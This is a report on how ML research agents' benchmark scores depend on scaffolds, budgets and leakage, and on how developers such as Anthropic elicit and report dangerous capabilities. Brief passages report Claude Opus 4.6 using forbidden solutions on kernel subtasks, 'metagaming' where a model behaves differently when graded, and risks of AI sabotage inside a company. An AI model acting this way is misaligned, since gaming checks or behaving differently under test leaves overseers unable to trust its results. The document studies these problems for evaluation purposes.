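|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3 |
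| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 70.2 |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 70.7 |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 | 70.7 |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 76.0 |

The last three rows come from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which ran its scaffold once at each time limit. With the extra day, the scaffold won 57 medals instead of 53. Three identical runs of *ScienceFlow* won 54, 53 and 51, so a difference of four could be partly luck.

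The best 24-hour score in these tables, leaving out Disarray, rose by 30 points between May 2025 and January 2026, but only by another 9 by November. One reason is that agents have stopped gaining medals on the easiest competitions. In *ScienceFlow*'s comparison, six results from five scaffolds have the same medal rate, 80.3%, on the 22 easiest competitions. ScienceFlow's lead came from the medium-difficulty competitions, where it won medals in 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for the best earlier agents.

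### Newer scaffolds with the same model

Some models appear on the board several times, which shows how far their scores rose without a new model.

| Model | Earlier entry | Later entry | Gain (points) | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE, 17.1 | R&D-Agent, 22.4 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master, 29.3 | InternAgent, 36.4 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent, 43.6 | Famou-Agent 2.0, 59.6 | 16.0 | 2.6 |
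| Gemini 3 Pro | Leeroo, 50.7 | PiEvolve, 61.3 | 10.7 | 1.0 |

Each gain is at least five standard errors, so variation between runs can't explain any of them. The DeepSeek-R1 pair is the best-controlled comparison, because both scaffolds had 12 hours and nearly identical GPUs. InternAgent's advantage came mostly from the easiest competitions, and on the hardest ones the two scaffolds had the same medal rate.

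The 16-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most impressive, because one team achieved it in under three months by improving its own scaffold. Neither version of the scaffold has public source code on the board, so outsiders can't check what changed.

The Gemini 3 Pro pair is less informative because both scaffolds also use GPT-5 for some steps, and the one month between the two teams' submissions doesn't show how long it took anyone to gain 10.7 points. Leeroo's score is also odd. According to a table by Du and colleagues, who built MLEvolve, it made valid submissions in 50.7% of runs and won medals in the same percentage, so every valid submission won a medal. No other agent in the table comes close to that. Perhaps the team uploaded only its medal-winning results and OpenAI's program counted the rest as failures, but the figures would look the same if the agent could tell which results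 would win medals and submitted only those.

### Newer models in the same scaffold

R&D-Agent's leaderboard scores were 22.4% with o1-preview in May 2025, 30.2% with o3 and GPT-4.1 in August, and 35.1% with GPT-5 in September.

With two of the later scaffolds, switching to a newer Gemini model added four to five points. MLEvolve rose from 61.3% with Gemini 3 Pro to 65.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Famou-Agent 2.0 rose from 59.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 64.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. Newer scaffolds added more for Gemini models, 16.0 and 10.7 points. In the controlled MARS grid, the best scaffold also had a larger effect than the newer model.

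Scaffolds don't necessarily matter more than models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a small improvement on Gemini 3 Pro, whereas GPT-5 is a large improvement on o1-preview. A better model also has less room to raise the score when the scaffold already wins most of the easy medals.

### Splitting one gain between model and scaffold

Between October 2024 and September 2025, the score rose from 17.1% for AIDE with o1-preview to 35.1% for R&D-Agent with GPT-5. The obvious way to divide this 18.0-point gain between scaffold and model is to change one at a time. Replacing AIDE with R&D-Agent while keeping o1-preview adds 5.3 points, and then replacing o1-preview with GPT-5 adds 12.7. By this method, the model accounts for about 70% of the gain.

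The steps could also go in the other order, with GPT-5 replacing o1-preview in AIDE first. That calculation needs a score for AIDE with GPT-5, which isn't on the board. If that score is x, the model gets x − 17.1 points of credit and the scaffold gets 35.1 − x. The interaction between model and scaffold is then

(35.1 − x) − (22.4 − 17.1) = 29.8 − x.

The table shows what would follow from three invented values of x.

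| AIDE with GPT-5 (%) | Credit to the model | Credit to the scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 4.8 |
| 29.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 33.0 | 15.9 | 2.1 | −3.2 |

The two orders agree only if x, GPT-5's score in AIDE, is 29.8%. If it were 25.0%, the scaffold would get more than half the credit in the second order, compared with 29% in the first. Both answers would be valid, because the 4.8 points of interaction appear only when the new model and the new scaffold are used together. Averaging the two orders is a common compromise, and in this example it would give the scaffold 7.7 points and the model 10.3, but it also requires the missing score.

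Even the 12.7 points aren't purely the effect of the model. R&D-Agent had 24 hours with o1-preview and 12 with GPT-5, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with equal time. On the other hand, the developers had four months between the two entries to improve the scaffold, and any improvements would have raised GPT-5's score. GPT-5 made a valid submission in only 53.3% of runs, but about two-thirds of its valid submissions won medals. Reducing failed runs could therefore raise the score considerably without any change to the model.

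In *Frontis-MA1*, a newer study, a new scaffold raised the share of published results matched on NatureBench Lite from 20% to 50%. A newly trained model in the new scaffold then raised it to 70%. Here too, the summary gives no result for the trained model in the old scaffold, so the gains of 30 points from the scaffold and 20 from the model are known only for changing the scaffold first.

### Other reasons for higher scores

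**Ensembles.** A change of model isn't always clear from the model column. Disarray combines two Claude models with GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, so its score can't be credited to any one of them. Access to several models is a real advantage, but it changes both the model and the scaffold in S(model, scaffold, budget, environment).

LoongFlow shows how test labels can influence a score without the agent reading them. *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) submitted the scaffold's results and code. A commenter then pointed out that the scaffold graded every candidate program against the test answers and used the grades to choose which ones to develop further. The longer such a search runs, the more the answers can influence the result. The commenter wanted a separate leaderboard for such entries. OpenAI accepted the submission and added a note about leakage to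 the leaderboard.

Nobody has measured how many points the leaks added. In the earlier AIRA experiment, using test scores raised the medal rate on the easiest competitions by 9 to 17 points, depending on the agent. Disarray leads PiEvolve by 10.6 points on those competitions and by 31.1 points on the hardest ones. Its four models, its scaffold and the leak may all have contributed to that lead.

An entry without a mark may still use leaked labels. OpenAI applies the mark when a team discloses that its agent uses them, so teams that disclose less are less likely to get one. Teams don't have to publish their code, and another commenter in the LoongFlow thread noted that nobody can check how a closed scaffold used the test set.

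An audit can change results. In nine competitions from its 80.0% run, *Praxist* (2026) discarded the best attempt and every program it descended from, then substituted a clean submission. This lowered the medal in four of them.

**Tuning on a public test.** Anyone can download the 75 competitions and grade their own runs, so a team can tune its scaffold on the same tasks it will report results for. Teams may also build knowledge of the competitions into the scaffold. MLEvolve has a library of recommended models for each type of task, which Du and colleagues compiled from open-source code and competition websites. When they removed both this library and the scaffold's memory of its own attempts, the medal rate on the 22 easiest competitions fell from 81.8% to 68.2%, a loss of three medals. That comparison does not separate the library's effect from the memory's. Such a library could also help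 with new tasks, but probably less than with old Kaggle competitions.

Newer models may also have seen solutions to public tests during training. Outside ML research, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says the company is building uncontaminated tests to replace this popular public test of software engineering.

Selective reporting can raise scores, because teams choose what to submit and which headline to give it. An entry by warlockee for a scaffold called Orze claimed medals in 20 of the 22 easiest competitions, from a single run. But its list replaces one of the official 22, on predicting taxi fares, with a different competition in which Orze won gold. According to warlockee, a grading fault caused the omission. If the taxi competition counts as a failure, the official score is 19 out of 22, or 86.4% instead of 90.9%.

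A small selection of tasks can also produce a high headline score. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.7%, based on medals in six of seven competitions with one run each. Famou-Agent 2.0 scores 71.4% on the same seven competitions but 59.6% on all 75.

Luck plays a smaller part on the full benchmark. If ten equally good teams each report an average with a standard error of 1.2 points, the highest average will be about 1.8 points too high. That is far too little to explain a rise from 17.1% to 61.3%, but it could easily decide which of several similar agents ranks first.

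A tiny improvement can raise an agent's medal rate if it moves a score past the medal threshold, while a large improvement that stays below the threshold leaves the rate unchanged. In *MLE-World*, one way of choosing experiments had a gold-medal rate 9.8 percentage points higher than another, but its average percentile rank was 4.4 points lower. A jump in the medal rate can therefore exaggerate how much the agent's work improved.

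### Is any of the scaffold gain real?

Controlled experiments suggest that a good part of the rise comes from better scaffolds. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared Pro² Agent with two simpler versions that used the same models, tools and budget, so differences in hardware or run time can't explain the results.

Before Pro² Agent writes a full solution, it examines the data and lists the problems most likely to limit the score. It then searches for ways to solve each one and gives every idea a belief between 0 and 1. The next experiment is the one with the highest value of

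belief / (earlier attempts at that problem + 1).

If the agent has already tried once to solve a problem, an idea for solving it with a belief of 0.8 has a priority of 0.4, so the agent first tries an idea with a belief of 0.5 for an untouched problem. Each experiment changes only one thing where possible, and the result raises or lowers the belief.

The table gives medal rates in percent on the 22 easiest competitions, averaged over three runs.

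| Version | First complete solution | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code directly | 12.1 | 30.3 |
| Searches for methods first | 28.8 | 36.4 |
| Pro² Agent | 57.6 | 66.7 |

The same models won medals with their first solution almost five times as often when the scaffold made them analyse the problem beforehand. Some of the gain may come from searching online rather than from the analysis, since winning methods for old Kaggle competitions are easy to find there. But the second version of the scaffold could also search, and did much worse.

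Pro² Agent also did well on PostTrainBench, which makes it less likely that its design suits only Kaggle competitions. It scored 30.7%, compared with 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in a general coding scaffold. This comparison is less controlled, because Pro² Agent had 24 hours on an A100 and the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had 10 hours on the faster H100.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

A gain of ten points on one test may mean more than ten points on another. To put improvements on a common scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

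1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a tool or a scaffold, and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would produce p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One clear example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times its compute, so the gain there is known only to be equivalent to more than a sevenfold increase. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

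Davidson and colleagues found a gain above five for most of the enhancements they surveyed, but they ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in the individual figures. A gain applies only to the test that produced it. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following, but none on many other language tests. Some enhancements also make the model use much more computing. One agent scaffold had a gain above ten on HumanEval but used about 80 times as much computing per problem.

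The gains also cannot simply be multiplied together, because two enhancements may fix the same weakness, and some, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, help large models more than small ones. The interaction problem therefore applies to differences in model size as well as to a change of model.

The method is hard to apply to current ML research agents because developers rarely publish training compute figures, and newer models differ in their data and training methods as well as in compute. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro in MARS scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in AIDE. Using the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain from MARS would require knowing both figures and assuming that the models differ only in compute. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tries to predict how such gains will grow, but warns that it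 contains a lot of guesswork and is only preparation for later experiments.

METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, which was almost entirely outside ML research, used a simpler measure, comparing each improvement with the step from one model generation to the next. OpenAI's post-training raised scores about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own scaffolds, which reflected roughly a year of its work, added only 8 points.

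METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. Later MLE-bench results suggest otherwise, at least for long ML tasks. One likely reason is that METR's agents had 500,000 tokens per task and had stopped improving by the time they used them, whereas an MLE-bench agent can spend a day testing its ideas. METR also chose tasks that suited its agents at the time and spent only a day or two improving the version of GPT-4 without post-training, so its figures could be too high or too low.

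### How often to retest a model

METR's safety margin has to cover improvements made before the next evaluation, so a longer wait requires a larger margin. If the best achievable score rises by r points a month and the margin is m points, the evaluator should retest within

m / r months.

The leaderboard gives a rough idea of r, the rate of improvement. With a margin of 10 points, o1-preview's rate (0.7 points a month) would allow almost 14 months between tests, DeepSeek-R1's (2.5 points) four months, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's (6.2 points) less than seven weeks. METR's 8-point gain over about a year implies an interval similar to o1-preview's.

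These intervals are only illustrative. The rates come from pairs of entries that happened to reach the leaderboard, and a leak or extra tuning would make r too high. But the best private scaffold may be well ahead of the public ones. Improvement is also uneven, so a fixed schedule could easily miss a new scaffold that appears the week after a test.

Combining a maximum interval between tests with triggers for earlier testing would make more sense. For ML research, reasonable triggers would be a new scaffold that clearly beats older ones with the same model, a cheap fine-tuning method that carries over to new tasks, or a large fall in the cost of long runs. A model that scores far below the level of concern can go longer between tests than one just below it.

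A retest should also include the original set-up. The same AIDE scaffold and model once scored 10.7 points higher in a different computing environment. An evaluator who ran only the new scaffold could mistake such a gain for better elicitation. Private tasks are also preferable, because scaffold developers can't have tuned their agents on them.

Retesting is most useful if the developer can still act on the result. A company that offers a model only through its own service can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. For an open-weight model, that buffer has to cover every improvement people might make for as long as they keep using the model.

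## How do developers elicit their own models, and what do the rules require?

The company that makes a model largely decides how hard to test it and when to test it again. It publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities and safety. The company's safety framework sets out which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

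### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests for a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

Anthropic gave the model various tools and revised the prompts after studying failed runs. It also tried different context lengths, self-reflection and external memory. It tested snapshots from several points in training, including "helpful-only" ones that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and considered every snapshot's scores.

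Each evaluation had 30 trials, and Anthropic usually reports the best one. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 30 averages about two standard deviations above the mean. Reporting the best trial suits tasks where an agent can measure its own result, such as making a program faster.

One set of tests has six tasks. The table shows the harder version where a task has several.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Threshold |
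|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 190× | 100× |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 |
| Building a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 4× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (two versions) | 21.0 and 22.0 | 12 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 90% |

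Anthropic names time-series forecasting as the only task on which Opus 4.6 missed a threshold, but the model's compiler also fell well short of passing 90% of the complex tests, which would represent about 40 hours of human work. On a second set of tests, based on scaled-down research projects, the model scored 0.612, just above the threshold of 0.6. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer rule out AI R&D-4.

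The account of these tests doesn't give the reasoning effort, token budget or time limit. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark outside ML research, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort and 65.4% at max effort.

The choice between the best run and the average can also decide whether a model passes a threshold. On 45 hard software engineering tasks, Anthropic's threshold is an average of more than 22.5 solved over ten trials, and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24. If the number solved per trial had a standard deviation of just one task, the expected score for the best of ten trials would be about 22.8. Opus 4.6 would probably have passed if Anthropic had used the best run, as it did in most of the other tests.

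### The kernel task

A kernel is a small program that carries out a demanding calculation on a chip, and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. Opus 4.6's best kernel speedup was 190× in Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427× in an experimental one, about 2.2 times as much.

Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about an hour to reach a 4× speedup, eight hours for 200× and 40 hours for 300×. By this measure, the new scaffold raised the same model's result from slightly less than a working day of expert effort to more than a working week.

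Anthropic takes the result as a sign of "capability overhang constrained by current tooling rather than fundamental model limitations", meaning that the model could already do more than the standard test had shown. It also considers it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolds are close to the AI R&D-4 threshold, and says its case for ruling it out is weaker than for any previous model.

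This is a large elicitation gap, but it comes from one task. Anthropic doesn't describe the experimental scaffold or say how many runs and tokens it used, so some of the gain may come from a larger budget. When Anthropic reviewed the tests, it also found that Opus 4.6 consistently used forbidden solutions in two subtasks of a kernel evaluation. It doesn't say in the system card whether this affected the 427× result.

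Claude Mythos Preview, the next model, reached 399× on this task, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, reports "a striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks. If Mythos Preview ran in the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 had already matched its kernel result two months earlier with a better scaffold. An observer who saw only results from the standard scaffold would have credited the whole improvement to the new model.

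### What Anthropic concluded

Because the automated tests couldn't settle the question, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on scaffolds and tools. This wording allows for future gains from elicitation, but each respondent had to guess how large those gains would be.

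Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered positively. Each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

Anthropic had a reason to follow up with the five respondents who answered yes, because several had given other answers that didn't fit. But it describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who answered no, and checking only the positive answers could lower the count but not raise it. METR's guidelines forbid evaluators from using their discretion over reruns to lower a score, and the same principle would be useful for surveys.

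The staff's comments are more informative than the count. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job but lacked context, tools and scaffolding, which would take significant effort to fix. Others reported that it missed simple solutions and struggled to revise its plans. Better elicitation might fix the lack of context, tools and scaffolding fairly soon, but it is harder to say whether it could fix the other problems.

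Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it still prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis.

### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Opus 4.6 came out. To rule out a dangerous capability, Anthropic had to show that its researchers, "given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model.

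Under the policy, Anthropic had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards. It therefore had to test versions without safety training and consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting could add. At a minimum, it had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. If it couldn't make a convincing case that the model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. On paper, a developer gains nothing from weak testing under this rule, because a poor test doesn't show that a model is safe.

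The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set fixed numbers for elicitation, but the current one, Version 3.4 (2026), has no clause on elicitation.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1% of compute | Enough to represent realistic attackers | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
| Margin | Sixfold scaling buffer | Room for later improvements, based on informal forecasts | No set margin |
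| New assessment | Every three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of better elicitation | Risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for significantly more capable models |

In version 2.2, effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic improvements. A model with four times the effective compute of an older model performs as if the developer had trained the older model with four times the compute.

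Anthropic dropped the fixed numbers in October 2024 because new research could make specific methods outdated and the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise buffer. It had also struggled to follow its own rules. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-k or prompts to reason step by step, but thought it was unlikely to have missed much. It also finished one round of tests three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation, and later extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work.

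These are good reasons for flexibility, but an outsider can much more easily check whether a company spent 1% of its compute on elicitation than whether it made a significant effort.

The realistic-attacker standard is also a poor fit for AI research. It makes sense for weapons, where the danger comes from someone who steals or misuses the model. For AI R&D-4, however, Anthropic was mainly concerned about sabotage from within the company by AI systems, which would have access to its best internal tools. Version 2.2 allowed for improvements available to a "moderately resourced group" without confidential information. An experimental scaffold built by the developer could fall outside that allowance.

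### A threshold based on the pace of progress

The current policy replaces AI R&D-4 with a much more demanding threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

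Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double the pace, it would be 81-fold (9²).

The second condition depends less on test scores, because the pace of real progress reflects the scaffolds and budgets the company actually uses. But measured acceleration is a late warning, since the models must already be speeding up the work. The policy therefore also includes acceleration that Anthropic expects, so the company still has to estimate what models could do.

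Anthropic's newer assessments also rely less on pass-or-fail results from a fixed test, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Instead, the company often compares a new model with one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5.

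A comparison like this does not require defining an absolute ceiling, but it is only sound if both models were elicited equally well. If the company has spent months learning how to elicit the older model, the new one may look weaker than it is. An underestimate of the older model's abilities would also carry over to the new assessment.

Anthropic's policy is voluntary and doesn't try to cover every legal duty. Anthropic notes that laws such as California's SB 53 may define catastrophic risk differently, and says it meets those requirements through separate documents. A law or an official code, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, could therefore require more testing than the policy does.

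### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists ML research as one of the framework's four main risk areas, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The company's "motivated bad actor" standard resembles Anthropic's earlier one and has the same weakness when applied to research done inside the company.

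*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the framework's latest update adds a "tracked" level, which triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This lower trigger gives some protection against weak elicitation, but the benefit is less clear for ML research. In the relevant part of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances), while the levels listed for ML research are critical ones.

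In its newer documents, OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with tests of behaviour, as opposed to research ability. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a warning that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. A model that does this might behave differently in a test than in real use.

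### The conflict of interest

A developer that elicits more capability from its model may face stricter requirements. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that crossed a threshold needed stronger safeguards. If even temporary measures failed, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, although it expected this to be rare. A company could make these requirements less likely to apply by testing weakly, without falsifying any result. A rushed schedule could have the same effect unintentionally.

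These policies were originally meant to tie costly safeguards to test results. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author helped METR develop the idea in 2023, describes them as a way to make companies work urgently on protections. But tying safeguards to test results also gives a company a reason not to find out how capable its model is.

Anthropic's current policy weakens that link. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the second standard unilaterally. Reporting a dangerous capability therefore commits the company to less, which is a drawback but should also reduce the temptation to test weakly.

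Anthropic does not appear to have deliberately tested its model weakly in the kernel case. It tried a stronger scaffold, published the result and acknowledged that the result made the AI R&D-4 threshold harder to rule out. However, crossing that threshold would have required little more from the company, which already had the required security in place and was writing the sabotage report anyway. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a high score meant delaying a release.

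OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence that a developer will accept such burdens, although it concerns cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which required stricter isolation and monitoring even for internal use, and paused work that didn't comply.

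A company's interests can also influence how it interprets a score. When Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated thresholds, Anthropic relied on its staff's judgement instead. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review, accepts that a narrow result can be valid but objects that thresholds exist for a reason. In Anthropic's defence, the tests were designed to rule out a capability. A model that fails them probably can't do a researcher's job, but one that passes may still be unable to manage a week of ambiguous work. Even so, replacing a test after a model has passed it leaves a lot to the company's discretion.

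### Outside testers and other checks

Outside testers have less reason than developers do to want a low score. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites METR findings that agree with its own assessment. But independence doesn't help much if testers have too little time to build a good scaffold. The review of the Opus 4.6 card criticizes Anthropic for giving outside testers only days and for having Claude do most of the evaluation of Claude with little human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that it used Opus 4.6 to repair its own test software under time pressure, though it doesn't think this created a significant risk.

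Under Anthropic's current policy, external reviewers of its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. They should comment publicly within 30 days on whether the evidence and reasoning are good enough, but they don't have to repeat the tests with better elicitation.

External review is mandatory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the new AI research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. If weak elicitation makes a model appear to fall below the threshold, it wouldn't trigger the review that might reveal the problem. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can request a review in other cases. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely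 on what the company says about itself. Google DeepMind's rules are less specific. In version 3 of its framework, the company promised to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate".

If developers published their margins, outsiders could check some of this reasoning without running their own tests. With the two kernel results, for example, anyone can see how much the new scaffold added and ask whether a similar gain on another task would cross a threshold. A developer could still choose a margin that keeps its model below the threshold, but it would have to defend that margin in public.

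Developers also have a commercial reason to elicit well, since customers compare scores. For the Opus 4.6 release, Anthropic tried prompting the model to use tools more than 100 times if possible and to write its own tests first. This prompt raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, from 80.8% to 81.4%. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic measured 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex in a shared scaffold and 64.7% in OpenAI's own, which suggests that developers put work into scaffolds that suit their models.

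This incentive is strongest for tasks customers buy, at budgets they will pay for. A week-long search for a better training method may be far too expensive for a normal product, so developers have less commercial reason to show how well a model can do it. They still have a reason to find out privately, because a scaffold that speeds up research would help them build the next model. But they may not want to share what they learn. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove trade secrets from public risk reports if it discloses the removal.

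## How should elicitation effort be reported?

MLE-bench has some of the clearest reporting rules of any ML research benchmark. Chan and colleagues ask teams to run each competition with at least three seeds and report the mean medal rate with its standard error, broken down by difficulty. The default is 24 hours on the benchmark's standard machine, but teams may use a different time limit or machine if they report the change.

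The leaderboard has columns for the scaffold, the models, the medal rates, the running time, the date, known leakage, and whether the code and grading reports are public. The running times show that seven of the 26 entries didn't use 24 hours. But the leaderboard has no columns for hardware, tokens, money or reasoning effort, and one team didn't disclose its model.

The leaderboard also has no column for how much work went into a scaffold. A team that tried 40 versions on the 75 competitions could have the same row as a team that tried one. Readers could get some of this missing information from source code, but 12 of the 20 entries added since the original paper have no public code.

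### Curves instead of single scores

After their experiments with large token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues recommended publishing scores over a range of budgets and comparing model generations at matched budgets. They also recommended that evaluators state and justify how many submissions the agent may make, what feedback it gets, and whether the budget goes to one long run or several short ones. Oracle feedback, for example, is easiest to justify where a real user could check answers by running code.

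AISI now reports reach and reliability at each budget alongside the overall score. This shows whether extra tokens let a model solve new tasks or only solve the same ones more often. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising.

AISI finds that agents use roughly thousands of tokens on software and cybersecurity tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. AISI hasn't tested whether ML research is similar, but if it is, a cap of 10 million tokens would be far too low for week-long projects.

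If a curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is a lower bound on what the same set-up would reach with more tokens. The run logs can also provide an upper bound. Suppose every run ends because the agent succeeds, gives up or hits the cap. Raising the cap can change only the runs that hit it, so

score at cap ≤ score with a higher cap ≤ score at cap + u,

where u is the share of all runs that hit the cap without succeeding. On TerminalBench, which is outside ML research, McFadyen and colleagues' models succeeded in 65.8% of runs with feedback and ran out of tokens in another 13.2%. More tokens alone could therefore have raised the success rate to 79.0% at most.

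This bound assumes that agents don't change their behaviour when they have a larger budget. It also covers only extra tokens, not a better scaffold. Still, evaluators already have the data on how runs ended, so publishing it takes almost no extra work.

### Reporting standards and shared software

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities. To meet the minimum for elicitation, a developer must list its prompting methods, sampling strategy, tools and scaffold. For full credit, it must also report token or time limits, settings such as temperature, how it designed its prompts, and the data used for any fine-tuning. Other criteria cover the number of runs, uncertainty, and results under different test conditions.

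A sample table in the standard shows why those extra results are useful. A hypothetical model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with a larger budget and the best of five answers as well. Readers can see how much the extra effort added, although the last step changes two things at once and uses the grader to pick the best answer.

The sample text also gives the size of the elicitation team and the time it spent, six full-time researchers for eight weeks. But the criteria call for an indication of effort, such as time spent, only for attempts to get around safeguards. STREAM so far covers only chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend it to AI self-improvement, which would bring ML research into its scope.

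Shared software can record some of this information automatically. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness, a program that runs many agents on many benchmarks in the same way and logs the tokens and cost of each run. The paper plots accuracy against cost and marks the agents that no other agent beats on both. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

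They also found that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice, so a report needs to give the provider and test date as well as the name. None of their nine benchmarks tests ML engineering. The closest, CORE-Bench Hard, tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Harnesses also can't log the weeks of work that went into a scaffold before the first run.

### How often papers state the set-up

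In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured current practice by auditing 18,574 academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a language model to extract details from the abstracts and from the 4,766 full texts they could get.

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to measure how far each paper's strongest model was behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

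The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date. For these, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The table shows how often the full text stated each part of the set-up, among papers to which it applied.

| Part of the set-up | Papers that state it (%) |
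|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2 |
| Date of the test | 18.4 |
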